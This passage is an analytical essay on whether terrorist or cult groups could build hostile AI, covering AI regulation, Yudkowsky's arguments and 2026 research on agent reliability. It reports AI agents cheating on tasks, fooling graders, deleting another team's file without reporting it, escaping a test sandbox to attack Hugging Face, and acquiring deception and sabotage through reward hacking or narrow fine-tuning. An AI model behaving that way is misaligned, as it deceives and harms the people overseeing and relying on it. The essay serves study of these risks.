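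#### The law in Europe and the United States

European law allows companies to publish weights but imposes duties on developers of the most powerful models. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers of free and open models from some paperwork, but not if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such a risk. The training run in the leading-model example costed earlier, at 3 × 10²⁷ operations, is 300 times that size. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing these duties.

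The United States has no general federal ban on publishing model weights and no requirement to get permission first. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a June 2026 executive order on voluntary government review of models before release. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, goes further by requiring the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and requiring developers to report critical safety incidents. Under that law, companies still decide whether to release a model.

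*Beyond the Binary* (February 2026), which compares several countries' rules on open-weight models, found that safety practices differed greatly between developers and between countries, and that there was no common standard for when companies should publish an advanced model. It recommends several levels of openness, with each model's level based on a rigorous assessment of its risks. That is more sensible than a single rule for all models, but it would have to include China, where Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are based. If only Europe and America adopted it, a malicious group would download a Chinese model instead. No law can retrieve the models that people already have.

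#### Preparing for attackers who have the models

Some governments have begun to plan on the assumption that limits on access will fail. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies believed powerful hacking abilities could no longer be restricted to well-meaning users. Uren agreed, and noted that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.

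Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model can find a certain kind of flaw six months before an open one can, its developer can let software makers use it to find and repair such flaws first. The benefit depends on how fast repairs reach the people who need them. Epoch's experiment exploited the delay between writing a fix and delivering it, when attackers can use the published fix to locate the flaw. A well-run browser team can shorten that delay, but a water company with twenty-year-old equipment may not be able to install the fix at all.

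So the fourth premise is fairly plausible for an attack on one neglected network, but much less plausible for an attempt to kill most people. The larger attempt would take longer, involve more physical work and face far stronger defenders. People would also have more chances to notice it, although Aum's neighbours noticed a lot and the police still didn't act in time.

### An earlier friendly AI as a shield

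Yudkowsky suggested another way the fourth premise could be false. In a 2008 essay that *Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI* quotes, he described a possible "first-mover effect", in which the future depends mainly on the first AI to cross some threshold of intelligence. He assumed that this AI could wipe out humanity if it were unFriendly, and that if it were Friendly it could prevent a hostile AI from coming into existence or from harming people.

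He gave three examples of how this might happen. An AI might improve itself into a superintelligence within weeks, before any rival project got that far. One AI might work out how proteins fold three days before a rival AI, develop nanotechnology six hours before it, and disable the rival. Or an AI might take control of the internet and keep other AIs out, then slow or stop the rival projects by economic or covert means.

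The leads in these stories are hours, days or weeks, whereas open-weight models trail by months. If such a threshold exists, a group relying on downloaded models would almost certainly cross it after a leading company. A group could avoid this delay by stealing or corrupting the leading company's model. Otherwise, malicious groups would mostly be a danger before anyone crossed the threshold, and what happened afterwards would depend on whether the company had made its AI friendly.

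It is uncertain whether any threshold works this way. AI has since become very good at predicting how proteins fold, but this gave nobody the power to shut down rivals. Several companies have stayed within months of one another, and the leader has changed. A milder effect does exist, because defenders with the newest models have a temporary advantage over attackers with older ones. Defenders have to keep renewing that advantage, and it helps stop particular attacks but comes nowhere near making hostile AI impossible.

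A shield able to block every hostile AI would also give its owners frightening power. It would have to detect secret projects anywhere and overpower them, and it could do the same to a newspaper, a parliament or an army. The LessWrong post accepted the logic of the first-mover effect but raised this concern. It expressed doubt that training programmers to think more rationally was nearly enough protection, and asked whether there was any way to give a group of people unlimited power without disaster.

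One reader suggested that the builders settle the AI's choices while they are still ordinary people who have to answer to others, but conceded that someone alone with the code would already hold great power. The post's author wondered whether the builders could hand the final decision to someone else, and another reader asked why the builders would expect that person to decide better. A third reader thought a rational programmer would build in his own wishes rather than humanity's wherever the two conflicted.

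Having outsiders watch the builders looks like the most workable of these ideas because it doesn't require anyone to be unusually virtuous. The outsiders would need the expertise to understand what they saw and the authority to halt the project. Governments would have to provide both the expertise and the authority before the AI crossed the threshold, and nobody knows where that threshold is.

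## Whether a hostile system would obey the group that built it

A malicious group's own system might not do what the group wanted, even if no outsider interfered. Yudkowsky made this point in 2004, in his first reply to the al-Qaeda question. If al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI, he said, the solar system would be "tiled with tiny copies of the Qur'an". The programmers would want a world that followed their faith, but they would get a machine that turned everything, including believers, into books. He then imagined the cautious, brilliant terrorists who might agree on a procedure with their enemies.

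The reply has four premises:

1. Giving an AI the goals its builders intend is very hard.
2. Terrorists would fail at it.
3. A powerful AI with the wrong goals would destroy its builders along with everyone else.
4. Careless academic or company researchers would probably build such an AI first.

If all four are true, terrorists' goals hardly matter. Yudkowsky wrote that he would worry about terrorists once he was "through worrying about" well-intentioned university researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital. He also suspected that the question gave people an excuse to go back to arguing about politics.

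He supported the first premise by arguing that a lethal AI is much easier to build than a safe one. A builder could combine designs that happened to work, let programs evolve, or simply use more computing power, and none of this requires knowing how to choose the machine's goal. In one of his examples, an AI that cares about a "reward button", which people press when the AI pleases them, might end up filling the solar system with ever-larger records of its own reward. He was also scornful of designers who planned to give a machine a list of moral commandments. He thought they were assuming that a machine would take the list the way an attentive human student would.

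### How well builders control current models

The point about the student is less convincing now than when it was made. Language models learn from human writing, and they usually take an instruction much as a person would. The user who set up ChaosGPT typed a few lines, and the agent started looking for ways to destroy humanity. It was incompetent, but it had understood the instructions. A group also doesn't have to solve the problem itself, because it can start from a model that a company has already trained to follow instructions. So the first two premises look false for ordinary requests to current models.

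They look better when the question is whether a model reliably follows instructions with nobody checking. The testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, including by fooling whatever scores the work or crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

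The last column below is calculated from the published rates. It assumes that a plan has ten tasks and that the agent cheats on each independently with the same probability.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Chance of ten tasks without cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 43% |
| Best of four open-weight models | 16.6% | 16% |
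| Worst of four open-weight models | 44.1% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | Under 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | Under 0.1% |

A group that wanted secrecy would need an open-weight model, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) puts open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst for cheating. The calculation is probably too pessimistic about real work, since a test that looks for cheating is likely to offer more chances to cheat. The rates are also imprecise. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%.

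Cybersecurity tests are closer to what a malicious group might want from an agent. In July 2026 UK AISI reported how often models broke the rules of such tests unprompted. An automated monitor read each run, and the institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor could miss cases. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates for five models, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. The models didn't always admit it when researchers asked. In one test, a setup error had made the task impossible, and the model kept trying until it contacted outside internet services and set off a security alarm. It did no damage, but an agent that behaved like that would be a serious risk to a group in hiding.

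#### Pleasing the grader

Cheating shows that a model sometimes ignores its instructions, but it doesn't show what the model is pursuing instead. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested one possibility, that training teaches a model to do whatever it thinks will be rewarded by its grader, the person or program that scores its work. In one example, the task was to produce a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

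Such examples are hard to count, because a model may be suspicious of what it reads in a prompt, or may act on a belief without mentioning it. So the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed the beliefs themselves. They took two copies of one model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and measured the "grader gap":

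grader gap = (how often a copy uses the style when it believes the grader wants it) − (how often the other copy uses it when it believes the grader wants the opposite)

If the first copy used the style 90% of the time and the second 4%, the gap would be 86 percentage points. A model that followed the other authority instead would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues ran this on successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run for capability, with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed small. Honesty followed the same pattern. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. What the model believed the grader rewarded heavily influenced whether the late version kept its promise, but made little difference for the early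 version.

As a check, the researchers measured a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, which was consistent with Redwood's view that cheating was less deeply ingrained in that model.

This resembles the reward button case but is milder. Customers never used these versions of o3, and choosing a coding style is far less drastic than filling the solar system. But the same trait would make an agent unreliable for a malicious group. If a cult scores its agent by the damage it reports, an agent that seeks a high score can break into a power station or write a convincing false report of having done so, which is usually easier.

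Adding agents may make this worse. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. A group that hoped to replace human accomplices with a few hundred agents might never find out how much of the agents' work was fake.

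### Emergent misalignment

The developers of most of these models wanted them to behave well, whereas a malicious group would want its model to behave badly towards particular people. There is some evidence about what happens when developers train a model to behave badly in one narrow way.

In 2025 Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on examples of code with security holes. The examples contained no threats or talk of power. When asked unrelated questions, the retrained model sometimes said it was willing to kill people or wanted to take over the world, while a copy trained on secure code did not. Betley and co-authors called this effect emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that a misalignment rate of 20% came from eight questions that Betley and co-authors had picked afterwards because they had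 produced interesting behaviour. On the 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 unfinished sentences, three times each, and another AI scored every completion from 0 to 10 for how well aligned it was. One sentence was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. In DeepSeek-V3.1's completions, the speaker would "end the friendship" if the model had been trained on secure code and "track them down and confront them with a gun" if it had been trained on insecure code.

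GPT-4o showed the effect again, most strongly on deception. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs, though three more did in one. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points below its twin, and Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points below its own. Both models have more than 200 billion weights.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment fell in all four model families it covered, which seems to conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein's results. But its two open models had 235 billion and 397 billion weights, both above the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect. It also used the eight hand-picked questions, which make the effect look bigger. The results are broadly consistent if large models are more susceptible. That would be awkward for a malicious group, because large models are generally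 more capable.

The effect appears late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies during training and found that the models had mostly learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of seven cases, a developer who stopped early could have kept at least 90% of the skill and avoided the misalignment altogether. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule instead, and found no strong run that fitted the narrow task equally well with less misalignment. Perhaps the last part of training causes most of the misalignment, in which case a developer has to give up a little skill to avoid it.

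Learning to cheat can have similar effects. The Decoder describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive, commit sabotage, consider harmful goals and cooperate with imagined bad actors. A malicious group might welcome the cooperation, but not the deception and sabotage.

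### Would a cruel system turn on its builders?

A group with members to protect wants a system that gives them a weight of +1 and outsiders a weight of −1. Training the system to give outsiders a negative weight might also lower the weight it gives members. These experiments don't settle whether it would, because none of them trained a model to be loyal to some people and cruel to the rest.

There are reasons to expect that training a system to be cruel to outsiders would also make it somewhat crueler in general. Training on insecure code made some models talk about murder, and cruelty to outsiders is much closer to general cruelty than insecure code is to murder. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the intended lesson and the side effect are harder to separate when the training subject is closer to the bad behaviour. With medical material, stopping training early avoided a spread to general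 untruthfulness in only 67% of cases.

But the coding examples may have taught a different lesson from the one a cult would teach. A model that writes a security hole and doesn't mention it is betraying the person it works for, so it isn't surprising that deception rose most. A cult's examples would show an assistant that is devoted to members and vicious to everyone else. Many people have learned to behave that way, and a model might too. Højmark and colleagues also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to flatter a different authority: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version sided with the authority it was trained to favour. So builders can train in a limited kind of loyalty, at least when only code style is at stake.

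The system would therefore probably be unreliable, and it could be outright hostile to its builders, though this is unproven. The group would struggle to tell which, because a model that seeks high scores will act loyal whenever it thinks the group is testing it. Anthropic employs specialists to look for such behavior, yet it admitted in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment so severe.

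A group's agent might also fail the group by acting too ethically. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) lists coaching whistleblowers among the failures of leading models acting as agents, along with sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A company may well consider such coaching a failure, but if a cult's agent coached a wavering member to go to the police, people outside the cult would welcome it.

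### What a disobedient system destroys, and whose comes first

Yudkowsky's third premise assumed a self-improving AI with the power to rearrange the solar system. No system that a group could run in 2026 comes close. When one of these weaker systems disobeys, it mostly wastes time, fakes a result or damages something at random, and the intended victims may be better off than if it had obeyed. Disobedience by a very strong system would threaten everyone, including its builders. The claim that a hostile system would do serious harm whether or not it obeyed is therefore much more likely to hold for a superintelligence than for a retrained open-weight model.

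The fourth premise has held up best. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The next month, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British evaluation had found agents from Anthropic and OpenAI taking unauthorised actions online. No terrorist group is known to have lost control of a comparable system.

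In 2004, Yudkowsky thought it mattered so much who built AI first because he expected the first serious failure to be the last. These failures weren't the last, so terrorists still have a chance to build their own system. By the time they try, they may have a downloaded model that benefits from whatever the companies learned.

### Two kinds of builder

A group with people to protect has a selfish reason to be careful. Suppose an insurgency would gain 10 from a system that obeys and lose 100 from one that turns on the insurgency's own villages. If q is the chance that the system turns, using it is worthwhile only if 10(1 − q) > 100q, so q must be below about 9%. Groups like RISE, which expect to be the only survivors, have even more to fear.

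For a group that wants everyone dead, including its own members, the 100 drops out of the sum, so the group has no reason to wait until q is low. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that terrorists could ignore researchers' guidance on aligning AI with human well-being and build a superintelligence without any safeguards. They expected safety standards to be of little use against such people for the same reason. Standards work on builders who fear an accident or a fine, but this group wants the kind of disaster that the standards are meant to prevent.

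Even an omnicidal group needs a competent system. It would not mind losing control of a system that kept killing, but it gains nothing from one that quits the task and fakes its reports. Cheating and grader-pleasing therefore hinder both kinds of builder, while the risk of a system turning on its makers deters only those that want some people to survive.

That deterrent also depends on the builders believing in the risk. A leader who thinks God guides the project may put q at zero, and so may one who has only seen the model behave well in demonstrations. Most malicious groups have people to protect, so honest publicity about how badly leading companies control their own agents might discourage a few of them, but it seems unlikely to discourage the groups that matter most.

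### Whether alignment research helps malicious groups

Yudkowsky held that without a technical solution, what a designer wants "will be irrelevant to the outcome". As technical solutions improve, what the designer wants matters more, and methods that make an AI obey a hospital would presumably make it obey a death cult too. The study of emergent misalignment provides a small example. Its finding about how to keep narrow training from spoiling a model's character was meant for honest developers, but malicious groups can use it too.

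A simple model shows what the objection depends on. Let c be the chance that a system does what its builders want. If it obeys a malicious group it does harm H, and if it disobeys any builder it does harm A. The expected harm from each project is then

malicious builder: cH + (1 − c)A

well-meaning builder: (1 − c)A

Suppose H is 100 and A is 10, and research raises c from 0.5 to 0.9. The harm from a malicious project rises from 55 to 91, and the harm from a well-meaning one falls from 5 to 1. Research then does more harm than good only if there is more than one malicious project for every nine well-meaning ones, and the real proportion is surely far smaller. If A is 1,000, because a disobedient system would be worse than anything the group had planned, the same research also reduces the harm from the malicious project, from 550 to 190. The objection is therefore weakest for the superintelligences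 Yudkowsky had in mind.

The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out the possibility that one malicious success is irreversible. Someone who thinks H could be human extinction won't be reassured by a ratio of nine to one. But abandoning the research wouldn't stop malicious groups from getting obedient models. Customers pay for models that follow instructions, so companies would keep making models better at it, and open-weight developers would follow.

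A better reply is that alignment need not mean obedience. Developers can train a model to serve its users within limits and to refuse orders to hurt people. Gray Swan measures how often attackers get past such refusals in a single attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 2.9% and 6.2%. These rates are low, but an attacker can try again. At 1.4% per attempt, fifty independent attempts would give about a 51% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.986⁵⁰), unless the company closed the account first.

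Refusals are weaker protection in an open-weight model because a group can train them away, though doing so may backfire. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defence ministry which fine-tuned a model to refuse less could accidentally produce one that deceives its users and sabotages their systems, and a cult would run the same risk with less expertise. They have not demonstrated this, and the thousands of models in circulation without safeguards suggest that many people don't find the drawbacks very serious.

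The work on grader-pleasing raises a further doubt about refusals. A model might refuse to help with a massacre because it gives weight to the victims, or because it has learned that graders reward refusing. While the grader is a company, the model refuses in either case. If a group retrained the model to believe that its new grader wanted the massacre, a refusal learned to please graders might disappear with very little effort. Højmark and colleagues similarly think that training against misbehaviour may change only what a model believes about rewards, not its preferences. Their method, which came out of alignment research, is one of the few ways to tell whether a refusal reflects a model's preferences or its beliefs about rewards.
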